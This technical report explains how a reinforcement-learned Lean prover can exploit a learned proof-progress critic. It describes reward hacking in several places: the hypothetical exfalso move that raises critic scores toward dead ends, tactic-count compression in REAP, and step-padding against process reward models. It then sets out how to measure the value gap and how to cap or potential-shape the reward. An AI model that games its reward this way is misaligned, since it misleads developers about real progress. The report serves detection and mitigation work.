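# Hardening proof-progress critics against exploitation by the prover policy

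## How a prover can exploit a learned measure of proof progress

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Researchers now train neural networks to write such proofs, largely by reinforcement learning. The network attempts a theorem, the proof assistant checks the attempt, and training makes the choices that led to an accepted proof more likely. This method has trouble with long proofs, because a network that never finishes a proof gets no reward. Some designers therefore add a second network, a proof-progress critic, which estimates how close an unfinished proof is to completion.

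A critic's estimate of proof progress can guide a search for proofs, and it can also serve as the prover's training reward. When it is the reward, training favours anything that raises the critic's score, including behaviour that brings the prover no closer to a proof. Machine-learning researchers call this reward hacking. It can happen without any intent on the prover's part if the critic makes a mistake and the prover trains long enough to find it.

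### A short proof and the machinery around it

*LeanTree* (2025), which presents a tool for running Lean proofs step by step, uses a small theorem about natural numbers as its example: if b = 0, then a − b = a. One way to prove it in Lean is this:

```
example (a b : ℕ) (h : b = 0) : a - b = a := by
  subst h
  exact Nat.sub_zero a
```

The brackets hold what the prover may assume, which is two natural numbers, a and b, and a hypothesis h that b is zero. The goal follows the brackets. The proof state at any point consists of the goals still open and the hypotheses available for each. A tactic is a command that turns one proof state into another. The tactic `subst h` replaces b by 0, which leaves the goal a - 0 = a, and `exact Nat.sub_zero a` closes that goal with a fact from Lean's library. The proof is then finished because no goals remain.

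The tactics build a proof term, a data structure that encodes the whole argument. While the proof is unfinished, the term has a hole for each open goal. Once every hole is filled, Lean passes the term to its kernel, the small trusted part of the program that accepts or rejects finished proofs.

A prover policy is the model that proposes tactics. It rarely gets a hard proof right in one run, so a search program executes many proposals in Lean, stores the resulting states, and returns to an earlier state when a branch stalls. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that pairs its policy with a value estimate of how much proof remains. The search uses both to choose where to look next. Searches can be large even when the policy is small. *REAP* (Wang, Ren et al., 2026) samples six tactics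 each time it queries its 1.7-billion-parameter policy and allows up to 8,192 simulations in one search.

### Paying for progress

The obvious reward for a prover is 1 if the kernel accepts its proof and 0 otherwise. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes this kind of binary signal as typical in theorem proving. Its big advantage is that it is very hard for a prover to get an invalid proof past the kernel.

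The reward for a complete proof is also very sparse. Suppose, for illustration, that a proof needs ten tactics in a row and the policy picks a workable one half the time. On average, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds, and the rest earn zero, even those that go wrong only at the last step. Search reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Before reinforcement learning, the model of Wang and colleagues solved about 19% of its training problems in a single search. Their method learns only from successful proofs, so a pass over the other 81% would have taught the model nothing. A zero also carries little information, because it can mean either that the goal has no proof or that the search missed one. This is why *FaithSieve* (2026), a method for evaluating written proofs with Lean, treats a failed or timed-out proof attempt as inconclusive.

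A critic scores the intermediate states of a proof. To train one, George, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LeanProgress*, ran an existing prover on theorems from two Lean collections, kept the shortest proof it found for each, and labelled every state in that proof with the number of steps left. They then trained a language model to predict this number and used its predictions to guide proof search. They name reinforcement learning as a promising next use, since the prediction could serve as a continuous reward during the proof, whereas a binary reward gives feedback only at the end.

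In general form, such a reward is

**total reward = R + w × S**

where S is the shaping reward, paid for intermediate steps, and w is the shaping weight, which sets how much S counts beside a finished proof. Sums like this exist in working systems. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, add a critic's score between 0 and 1 to the fraction of proof attempts that compile. That gives the critic a weight of 1, and a proposed subgoal with no compiling proof at all can score as high as one whose every attempt compiles but which the critic rates at zero. The models in that system are frozen, though, and the sum only directs the search, so a bad critic score wastes attempts on one theorem and leaves the prover as it was. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) does put a combined reward into training, with the intermediate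 part coming from Lean's feedback on each tactic and no learned critic involved.

Extra reward does not always help, even when nothing goes wrong. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) reports no obvious improvement from rewarding structural features such as the number of tactics in a proof.

### The exfalso example

Take another theorem about natural numbers, with nothing assumed about a and b:

```
a b : ℕ
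⊢ a + b = b + a
```

The symbol ⊢ marks the goal. The tactic `exact Nat.add_comm a b` finishes the proof. Lean also accepts `exfalso` here, which changes the goal to `False`. This is sound because anything follows from a falsehood, so a proof of `False` also proves the original goal. Mathematicians often use this step in proofs by contradiction, when the hypotheses already conflict. Imperial College London's help page *exfalso* warns against using the tactic anywhere else, because without a contradiction in the hypotheses the new goal can't be proved.

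Here, two arbitrary natural numbers don't yield a contradiction, so the new state is a dead end even though the theorem is still true.

Suppose a critic outputs a probability of success and has learned to treat short goals as nearly finished. It gives the first state 0.30 and the second, whose goal is a single word, 0.80. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) Its estimate has risen by 0.50, although the actual chance of a proof has fallen to zero.

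A critic could easily learn such a rule. George and colleagues and Wang and colleagues train their predictors only on states from successful proofs, as do Kripner and Straka (2026) in *NanoProof*, a prover whose critic estimates the depth of the remaining proof. Every state in such data is provable, so whenever `False` appears as a goal, the hypotheses contradict each other, and the proof is often a few steps from complete. *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018), which used another kind of prover, also included states from failed searches and gave them a target value of 0. None of these papers reports a critic that mistakes `exfalso` for progress. The example is hypothetical, but training only on successful proofs makes it possible.

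What does the mistake cost? Let S be the critic value of the state where an attempt ends, count a finished proof as 1, and set w to 0.5. An attempt that gets stuck near the starting state earns 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15. An attempt that plays `exfalso` and stops earns 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. A finished proof earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. (A designer could instead pay for the change in a score from step to step, treating the score as a potential; the move itself would then bring in 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25.)

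For a theorem as easy as a + b = b + a, a finished proof earns much more reward than the exploit, so a competent policy has little reason to use `exfalso`. But `exfalso` applies to any goal, so the same exploit is available on hard theorems. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability p, and failed attempts end in states valued at 0.30, the expected reward for an honest attempt is 1.5p + 0.15(1 − p). This is less than the exploit's 0.40 when p is below about 0.19. At w = 0.1 the break-even point drops to about 0.05, but many training problems will still fall below it. The exploit has the largest advantage on theorems that finished-proof reward could not reach, which are the ones the designer added the critic to help with.

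### Three ways to get a high score without a proof

A high critic value on a state that never yields a proof can come about in three ways, and they call for different repairs.

Any learned estimate of proof progress is sometimes wrong, even on states much like its training data. On theorems held out from training, the LeanProgress predictor gets the number of remaining steps exactly right 75.8% of the time. Its average error is 3.15 steps overall and 5.05 steps for proofs of more than 20 steps. These ordinary prediction errors can be too high or too low, and a standard test on held-out data will show them. On their own, they mostly add noise to the reward.

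As a prover trains, its policy reaches new kinds of proof states, and the critic's accuracy on old proofs is weak evidence of its accuracy there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), a general reinforcement learning paper, illustrates the problem with fitted curves, where a more flexible function can match its sample points closely and still be less accurate between them. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis of provers that learn values from past data, has a similar limit because its assumptions cover only the region of states and actions the prover occupies, not the rest of the proof-search space. A policy that starts to use `exfalso` without a contradiction at hand has left that region. This can happen by accident, before the reward has influenced the policy.

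Training a prover to choose the tactics a critic rates highest selects for overestimates, even when the critic is unbiased. As an illustration, suppose a state offers 20 tactics, each with a true chance of success of 0.30, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. The top-rated tactic will have an average rating of about 0.49, or about 0.55 if there are 100 tactics. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines this overestimation as the expected value of the highest estimate minus the highest true value.

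Search also favors the states a critic scores highest, and a result from LeanProgress may show some of the damage. LeanProgress ranked states by a weighted blend of predicted remaining steps and the policy's own probabilities. Search proved 41.4% of the test theorems with no weight on the predictor, 45.2% with a weight of 0.2, 44.5% with 0.5, and 18.5% with the predictor alone. The predictor thus improved search when combined with the policy's probabilities but made it much worse when used alone. That drop cannot be attributed entirely to the predictor's errors, because the last setting also discards the policy's probabilities, and no prover was learning from the score.

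Reinforcement learning can exploit a critic's errors further than search because it trains the policy on them. If `exfalso` earned 0.40 where other failures earned 0.15, the updated policy proposes it more often and on more theorems. Errors that differ from state to state do the most harm because they can change which action looks best. According to the 2015 Double Q-learning paper, overestimating all values by the same amount might not change the resulting policy.

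The REAP experiments contain the closest real case in Lean, although the flaw there is in the quantity being predicted rather than in a critic's estimate of it. Wang and colleagues measure a proof's length by its number of tactics, and their value estimate predicts that length. On 151 problems that three successive versions of the model all solved, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps before reinforcement learning to 11.2 and then 5.2. Between the second and third versions, the median tactic grew from 23 to 66 characters, and the median time Lean needed to evaluate one rose from 15.2 to 43.2 milliseconds. The policy was packing several operations into a single tactic, which lowers the count whether or not it reduces the work. In the final training stage, Wang and colleagues had also begun to keep at most two successful proofs per theorem, choosing those with the lowest estimated length,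 which presumably strengthened the incentive to combine operations. All these proofs are valid, and Wang and colleagues regard part of the compression as real improvement. A prover can exploit a learned critic in the same way, and can also exploit the critic's own errors.

### What the kernel protects

A prover cannot use `exfalso` to get a false theorem past Lean. According to Lean's reference manual, every tactic produces a term that the kernel checks, so even a bug in a tactic does not threaten soundness. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, classes tactics as untrusted code. After `exfalso`, the prover has a partial term that amounts to `False.elim` applied to a hole of type `False`. Because nothing can fill that hole, the kernel never receives a finished proof and R stays at 0.

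S rewards the step before there is a finished proof for the kernel to check. The kernel doesn't measure how promising an unfinished term is, and Lean's other feedback doesn't help, because the partial term is well-formed and the tactic ran without error. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) argues that a reward model for Lean must evaluate a step against the proof state it acts on, since a true statement can be useless for the current goal. That is right, but `exfalso` still passes because it is a valid step in this state. A valid step can make the proof impossible to finish, and determining whether it has done so can be as hard as proving the theorem.

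Critics with careful instructions have the same problem. *IneqAgent* (2026), a system for proving inequalities, has a language model score each step from 0 to 1. Its prompt forbids credit for longer text, cosmetic edits, unsupported claims, or removing Lean's "proof missing" placeholder without a valid proof, and requires the model to check claimed progress against Lean's output. But for the `exfalso` step, Lean's output would show an accepted tactic and one short goal remaining, which could still look like progress.

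Even R needs safeguards, since the kernel protects it only if the complete proof reaches the kernel and someone checks what the proof depends on. Kripner and Straka found that the interface they used to run Lean had accepted some invalid proofs, so they export every finished proof and verify it separately. Vamshi and Yang audited proofs that had compiled and passed the usual scan on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. For one of their prover models, with 32 attempts per problem, they had to discard 4 apparent successes from plain sampling and 11 from tree search. The kernel is also software and can have bugs. Carneiro, who built a checker for Lean in Lean itself, reports that the work exposed one soundness bug, which has since been fixed.

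The repairs have a sensible order. The first step is to measure the value gap, the difference between the critic's average value and the share of the same states that the prover can finish, because a rising score alone doesn't show whether the prover is improving. The next is to limit the reward the critic can give, which is quick and helps even while the critic is still wrong. Better training data takes longer because every new label requires new proof attempts. Even with better data, the critic will encounter unfamiliar states, so its reward should also shrink where its estimate is uncertain. The last step is to test the repaired critic by training a new prover against it, since the old prover's states contain only the mistakes that the old training happened to find.

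## Measuring the gap between critic value and proof success

A critic value of 0.80 is a forecast that the prover will finish the proof from that state about four times in five. The way to check such forecasts is to try to finish the proofs:

1. Take a random sample of the unfinished proof states that the current policy visits in training.
2. Record the critic value of each state.
3. Run a new proof attempt from each state, always with the same policy and the same search budget (the attempts, tactic calls or time allowed).
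4. Send every finished proof to the kernel and count only those it accepts.
5. Subtract the share of states proved from the mean critic value to get the value gap.

The share of states proved is the realized proof success. Suppose 400 states have a mean critic value of 0.62 and the prover completes a proof from 164 of them. Success is then 0.41 and the gap is 0.21. (These numbers are illustrative, as are all the later ones built on the same 400 states.)

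If the 400 outcomes are independent, the standard error of the success rate is √(0.41 × 0.59 / 400), or about 0.025. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is then about 0.16 to 0.26, ignoring the smaller uncertainty in the mean critic value.

States from one theorem are not independent. They share hypotheses and often need the same lemma, so a policy that can't supply the lemma will fail from all of them. Suppose the sample has ten states from each of 40 theorems, and outcomes within a theorem have a correlation of 0.5. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, and the standard error rises to 0.058. The 400 states hold about as much information as 73 independent ones, and the interval for the gap widens to 0.10 to 0.32. George and colleagues dealt with the same dependence in their Lean data by keeping all the states of a theorem on the same side of the train/test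 split. For the value gap, the simplest fix is to take one state per theorem. Otherwise, the interval should come from resampling whole theorems instead of single states.

For estimating the average gap, extra compute is usually more useful on new theorems than on repeated attempts from the same state. Repeated attempts are useful for measuring how wrong the critic is about a particular state.

### Policy, budget and sampling rule

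Whether a proof state counts as a success depends on the policy that tries to finish the proof and the budget it has left. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* accordingly labels an action at a given state by whether the prover, continuing with its remaining budget, reaches a verified proof. The gap between critic value and proof success is therefore well defined only for a stated policy and budget.

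Lean's error messages cannot replace these attempts. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* describes an ideal value function that rises along error-free tactics and drops to zero at the first error, where value is the probability of completing a valid proof from a given prefix. The paper presents this as an interpretation of its rewards, not a guarantee, and the earlier `exfalso` example is an exception.

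The effect of the policy is easiest to see in work on process reward models, which score the steps of ordinary written solutions and are the informal counterpart of proof-progress critics. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of such a model in two. If v is the score, q_old the success rate of the policy that generated the training labels, and q_now the success rate of the policy in use, then

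**v − q_now = (v − q_old) + (q_old − q_now)**

The first bracket is the model's own error, and the second comes from the change of policy. The experiments used maths problems with images. With the policy unchanged, errors on familiar kinds of problem centred on zero. When a weaker 2-billion-parameter model finished the solutions, the scores were too high on average, and more so on an unfamiliar problem set.

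The policy usually improves during prover training, so a critic trained on last month's outcomes will be too pessimistic about states of a familiar kind. This pessimism can cancel out the critic's overestimates elsewhere when the gap is averaged. If half the states are overrated by 0.15 and the other half underrated by 0.15, the average gap is zero. It's worth also running attempts from the same states with a frozen copy of an early prover. Any change in the gap measured with the frozen prover must come from the states or the critic, since the prover and the budget stay fixed.

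The search budget matters about as much. Hubert and colleagues report that extending AlphaProof's search from 2 minutes to 12 hours per problem on one Google TPU raised its solve rate by more than 10 percentage points on two of their benchmarks. With the same critic values, the gap on those problems would therefore be more than 0.10 smaller at the larger budget. Attempts from 400 states would take about 13 TPU hours at 2 minutes each, compared with 4,800 at 12 hours. The sensible choice is to use the budget that the critic's training labels assumed and run a longer search on a small subsample of the failures.

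AlphaProof also tries to disprove statements, so each of its attempts ends in a proof, a disproof or a timeout. Adding disproof attempts makes the measurement more informative, because a refuted state has a success rate of zero at any budget. A refutation is a kernel-checked proof that a goal is false under its hypotheses. The `exfalso` state is easy to refute, because its hypotheses all hold when both numbers are 0, but its goal is `False`. If a search refutes 90 of the 236 failed states in the example, no budget could have raised success above 310 out of 400, and any high critic value on those 90 is a mistake.

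Ideally, states are sampled in proportion to how often the prover received the critic's reward on them. If the prover receives S only at the state where an attempt ends, the sample should consist of such end states. LeanProgress shows how much the mix of states can matter. Most proofs in its original data had one or two steps, and the average was 2.47. George and colleagues raised the average to 10.1 by keeping only 1% of the data from proofs of up to five steps and all of the data from proofs of more than 20. Their overall error of 3.15 steps applies to this rebalanced mix. On the original mix, the error would probably be nearer to the 1.12 steps they measured for the shortest proofs. Neither figure would describe a prover in training, whose states come largely from failed attempts.

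States with several open goals need care because some critics score one goal at a time. The critic in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020) learned to predict whether a goal encountered during search was eventually resolved. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) multiplies the values of subgoals to get the value of their parent goal, assuming for simplicity that their solvability is independent. If two goals each have a 0.5 chance of being closed and the same missing lemma decides both, the product is 0.25, but the true chance of closing both is 0.5. An underestimate like this can hide an overestimate elsewhere, so the comparison should use the value assigned to the whole state and count a success only when every goal is closed.

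### Critics that predict remaining steps

Many Lean critics predict a number of steps instead of a probability, so their predictions can't be compared directly with the prover's success rate. One solution is to convert each predicted length into the success rate measured for it before training against the critic begins, using proof attempts from a sample of states. If the prover initially proves 70% of the states with a prediction of three steps, then three steps is converted to 0.70. If it later proves only 40% of such states, the gap is 0.30. The conversion has to stay fixed, because refitting it at every checkpoint would erase the gap by construction.

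Evaluators can also compare predicted and actual steps on the states that the prover finishes. This catches errors of length but leaves out dead ends, which have no actual length. A critic could become perfectly accurate on finished proofs while rating thousands of hopeless states as two steps from the end. Evaluators therefore also have to report the share of unproved states at each predicted length.

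The critic's value and the measured proof length are comparable only if they count steps the same way. AlphaProof gives a reward of −1 for each tactic, but when a proof splits into independent subgoals, its value counts only the longest branch. If the branches take three and five tactics, an accurate critic predicts five remaining steps, while a count of all the tactics gives eight. Comparing the two would make the critic look too optimistic.

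The prediction should also come directly from the critic, not from the search tree. Wang and colleagues, who also measure value in negative steps, ran the search with every predicted value fixed at zero. On 193 problems, the starting state still ended up with an average value of −11.0, while the proofs averaged 17.4 tactics. The search produced that value without the critic, so comparing it with proof length would not have tested the critic.

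### Calibration by score band

An average gap of 0.21 could mean that the critic is slightly too optimistic everywhere or badly wrong about a few kinds of state. Sorting the 400 states by critic value shows which:

| Critic value | States | Mean value | Proved | Success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 40 | 0.14 | 6 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 80 | 0.40 | 30 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 120 | 0.62 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
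| 0.75 to 1 | 160 | 0.85 | 68 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

This critic is well calibrated below 0.50, meaning that its values match the success rates. The top band produces about four fifths of the overall gap. The prover succeeds slightly less often there than in the band below, although the difference could be chance in a sample this small. The top band matters most for training because the reward steers the policy towards those states.

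The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the critic value and the outcome across states, with 1 for a proof and 0 for a failure. Giving each state in the table its band's mean value produces a Brier score of about 0.31. A critic that gave every state a value of 0.41 would get a better score, 0.24, even though it would be useless for choosing between states. Expected calibration error is the absolute gap in each band, averaged over the states, which is 0.21 here. It would be zero for the constant critic. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) warns about this weakness of measures based on bands. It also points out that the Brier score usually stays above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, so neither measure is sufficient alone.

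Park and colleagues applied this procedure to process reward models. They had language models solve competition problems in ordinary text, cut the solutions off after each step, completed each fragment several times, and compared the share of correct final answers with the reward model's score. When R1-Qwen-7B wrote the solutions, the Brier score was 0.15 on MATH500, a set of moderately difficult problems, and 0.41 on problems from the much harder AIME competition. Counting only overestimates, the scores were 0.11 and 0.40, so overestimates made up nearly all of the squared error on the AIME problems.

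That version needs several attempts per state, because with a single attempt every failure looks like an overestimate, even one from a state that the critic correctly rated at 0.30.

Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worse when weaker models write the solutions, but their own AIME figures don't fit that very well. The Brier score was 0.19 for the weakest of the six models, which almost never solved an AIME problem, and 0.41 for R1-Qwen-7B, which solved the most. Perhaps the reward model gave low scores to the weakest model's bad steps but high scores to fluent reasoning that turned out to be wrong. If so, and if the same holds in Lean, a prover could widen the gap just by making its failed attempts more plausible.

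Rescaling the scores can repair some of this. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) substantially improved calibration on MATH500 and AIME in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, but the process reward models they rescaled already ranked reliably. A rescaling that preserves order can't fix a critic that ranks states wrongly. If more data confirmed that states in the table's top band are harder to finish than those in the band below, the critic would need retraining.

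The gap on hard theorems needs its own figure because an average that includes easy theorems can hide it. The same 400 states might include 300 from easy theorems, with a mean value of 0.61 and a success rate of 0.53, and 100 from hard theorems, with a mean value of 0.65 and a success rate of 0.05. The gap is then 0.08 on the easy theorems and 0.60 on the hard ones, and the overall gap of 0.21 describes neither group. Theorems have to be classified as hard using earlier attempts, for instance by the prover before reinforcement learning. If a theorem counts as hard because the measured attempts failed on it, the hard group will show a large gap no matter how good the critic is.

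The highest-scored states also need extra sampling. The top 5% of a sample of 400 is only 20 states, which gives a standard error of about 0.11 on their success rate. Scoring states takes little compute, so an evaluation can score many thousands without attempting any proofs, then use part of the search budget on a random selection from the top.

### Selection bias

Picking the highest score favours overestimates, so a large gap on highly scored states doesn't prove that the policy has learned to exploit the critic. If eight states each have a true chance of success of 0.40, and the critic makes the same random errors as in the earlier example with 20 tactics (standard deviation 0.10), the highest score averages about 0.54. A sample of these top-scored states would show a gap of about 0.14 even before the prover had trained against the critic.

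A log of the states that a critic-guided search expanded is a biased sample, because the search selected those states for their high critic values.

Selection can do good and inflate the scores at the same time. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where true values and errors are both normal and independent. Of the amount by which a score exceeds the average, the real part is

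**Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))**

where X is the true value and Z the error. If the eight states' true chances also vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, this fraction is one half. The best score then averages about 0.60, and the true chance behind it about 0.50. The critic has raised the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.50 and still shows a gap of 0.10.

Taking two samples at every checkpoint can separate selection from exploitation. The first is a random sample of states that the policy reaches when it proposes tactics without help from the critic. The second contains the top-rated state from each group of eight candidates. In the simple example above, the gap starts near zero in the random sample and near 0.14 in the selected one. Both gaps stay there as long as selection is the only problem. If the policy learns to produce overrated states by itself, the gap in the random sample grows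 too. Late in such a run, the two samples may look alike because all eight candidates contain the same exploit.

The random gap can also grow when the policy drifts into unfamiliar territory for reasons unrelated to the critic's reward. One can control for this by training a copy of the prover for the same number of steps with the shaping weight set to zero, and measuring its gap with the same critic. Only the excess over the control's gap is evidence that training on the critic's reward caused the growth.

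A single measurement of the gap gives little information. Two provers can both reach a mean critic value of 0.62 and a success rate of 0.41. If one started at 0.48 and 0.27, its success rate rose as much as its critic value, and the gap stayed at 0.21. If the other started at 0.45 and 0.41, its critic value rose without any increase in proof success, a problem that can be detected only by comparison with the earlier measurement.

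Small changes in the gap between checkpoints are mostly noise. With 400 independent states at each checkpoint, the difference between two gaps has a standard error of about 0.035, so a rise of less than about 0.07 is weak evidence that the gap has grown. Dependence between states increases the standard error. Drawing states from the same theorems at every checkpoint reduces the noise, as does fixing the policy's sampling temperature and the other search settings.

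### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves

The best-known measurements of a learned reward diverging from the true one come from chat models. Gao and colleagues studied how far one can train against a reward model before the results get worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and used the gold model's score as the true score.

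The experiments used two optimization methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning updates the model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Their curves measure optimization by distance from the original policy. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and d is its square root. The gold score R, set to zero at the start, follows

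**best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)**

**reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)**

The constant α reflects the early gain and β how quickly it wears off. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully at n = 60,000. They warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

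Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion, as the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This gap was interpreted as a sign of how far the policy had exploited the proxy, and the value gap in a prover is worth tracking for the same reason.

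If the proxy score were just the gold score plus independent normal noise, selecting on it would open a gap between the two, but the gold score would still rise whenever the proxy score did. Selection bias of this kind therefore can't explain why the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the proxy had trained on. For a prover, this suggests that a widening gap is a warning when proof success is rising, and much stronger evidence of overoptimization when proof success is falling. Overoptimization here means training past the point where a higher learned score still brings more proofs.

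The general pattern has held up better than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted its results, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and found that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further training brings no real gain and may overoptimize. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Their theory assumes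 that the comparisons are picked in advance, but a team training a prover can collect labels on the states that its current policy visits, which might get around the limit.

These constants should not be carried over to a Lean prover. The experiments above scored whole responses to prompts, while a critic scores states partway through a long search. Gao and colleagues' gold model was itself a neural network, and they note that it may share errors with the proxies, whereas the kernel independently checks every finished proof. Their policy's only reward was the proxy score, but a prover still earns R for real proofs. Since exploits benefit the policy mainly on hard theorems, total success might level off without falling, which is another reason to measure those theorems separately.

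### Detecting overoptimization during training

Distance from the original policy is an unreliable warning sign, although measuring it requires no proof attempts. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, and they note that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour considerably with little increase in KL. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that severe overoptimization routinely occurs even under strict KL limits. For example, a prover that adds one `exfalso` at the end of each failing attempt has changed very little by this measure.

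The survey covers two kinds of alternative. Evaluator stress tests make controlled changes to the policy's outputs during training and check whether the score changes with features that shouldn't matter. The Cluster Separation Index looks for outputs whose internal representations in the reward model lie far from the normal ones. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) also uses internal representations, but it trains its detector, called an auditor, on exploits found by a second model that attacks the reward model.

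Such detectors also make mistakes. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) tested automatic detectors on 15,247 training episodes from Atari games, simulated robots and other environments. They reached 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall, so about one alarm in five was false and the detectors missed nearly one case of reward hacking in five. They added less than 5% computational overhead.

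For chat models, indirect signals like these are often the only option, because checking the true quality of an answer needs human judgment. A prover's developers can run the proof attempts and see whether they succeed. The indirect methods are still useful between measurements, when running hundreds of searches would take too much compute. For example, a stress test that needs no proof search could apply `exfalso` to Lean states whose hypotheses are known to be consistent and count how often the critic value rises, which should never happen.

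*SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict reward hacking before training from a few reference runs, defines onset as the first training step where at least half of the sampled attempts show hacking. That definition is clear enough for research, but an alarm based on it would come late. If half of a prover's attempts end in states that the critic rates 0.80 but that have no chance of a proof, those attempts alone add 0.40 to the value gap. With 400 independent states per checkpoint, a rise of 0.10 would already stand out from the noise, and it would take only an eighth of the attempts ending this way to produce it. Setting alarm thresholds before training, separately for the random sample and the hard theorems, leaves time to respond while most of the policy's behaviour is still sound.

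## Choosing, capping and annealing the shaping reward

How much a prover can gain from a critic's mistakes depends on how the training code turns critic values into reward. Suppose a prover faces the goal a + b = c. The tactic `rw [Nat.add_comm a b]` swaps the first two numbers, which leaves b + a = c, and `rw [Nat.add_comm b a]` swaps them back. The two goals are equivalent, so the round trip achieves nothing. Suppose also that the critic rates the first goal 0.30 and the second 0.45. (These values are illustrative, as are all the numbers below that don't come from a named study.)

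The table compares three shaping-reward rules on this loop and on the earlier `exfalso` move, which raises the critic value from 0.30 to 0.80 but leads to a dead end. The rewards shown have not yet been multiplied by the shaping weight w.

| What the prover receives | One round trip | `exfalso`, then stop |
|---|---|---|
| The critic value of each new state | 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Increases in critic value only | 0.15 | 0.50 |
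| Signed changes, undiscounted | 0.15 − 0.15 = 0 | 0.50 |

A prover that receives the critic value as a reward at every step earns more the longer it keeps going. At w = 0.1, fourteen round trips through the same states earn a total of 1.05, more than the reward of 1 for a finished proof. Rewarding only increases in the critic value weakens this incentive, but 67 round trips still earn as much as a proof. Giving no reward for states the prover has already visited would stop this loop, but not one in which the prover adds a trivial hypothesis on each trip so that no state repeats.

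*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a well-known example of such a loop from 1998. A program learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress and learned to ride in circles instead of reaching its goal.

Rewarding every step with a learned score has failed in a similar way in informal mathematics. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to solve maths problems, rewarding it for a correct answer and adding a process reward model's score for each step. The model learned to write many short, empty steps, some of them a single word or an emoji, and one such solution scored a total of 146.42. After one pass through the training problems, accuracy on the MATH benchmark had fallen from 24.9% to 11.2%.

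### Potential-based shaping

Signed changes make the loop worthless because the prover has to give back each gain when it leaves the higher-rated state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. Their shaping reward for moving from state s to state s' is

**F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)**

Here Φ is the potential, which can be the critic value, and γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 by which a reward shrinks for every step of delay. Over two tactics, the discounted payments add up to

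[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The middle state cancels. The same happens to every intermediate state in a longer attempt, so after T tactics the total is

**S = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)**

If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The prover doesn't choose the theorem it starts from, so this amount is the same whatever it does. Adding the same constant to every policy's expected reward doesn't change their ranking, so the policy that earns the most from finished proofs alone is still optimal. This holds however inaccurate the critic is, even if it rates every `False` goal at 0.80.

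Single steps within a loop can still pay, as Bahrpeyma points out. The theorem only rules out raising the total by looping.

The discount factor in the formula must be the one used in training. If training discounts by 0.99 but the code uses the plain difference Φ(s') − Φ(s) as the reward, each round trip in the example yields 0.15 − 0.99 × 0.15 = 0.0015. Repeating it forever would yield a small gain of about 0.075 in total, which the correct formula eliminates.

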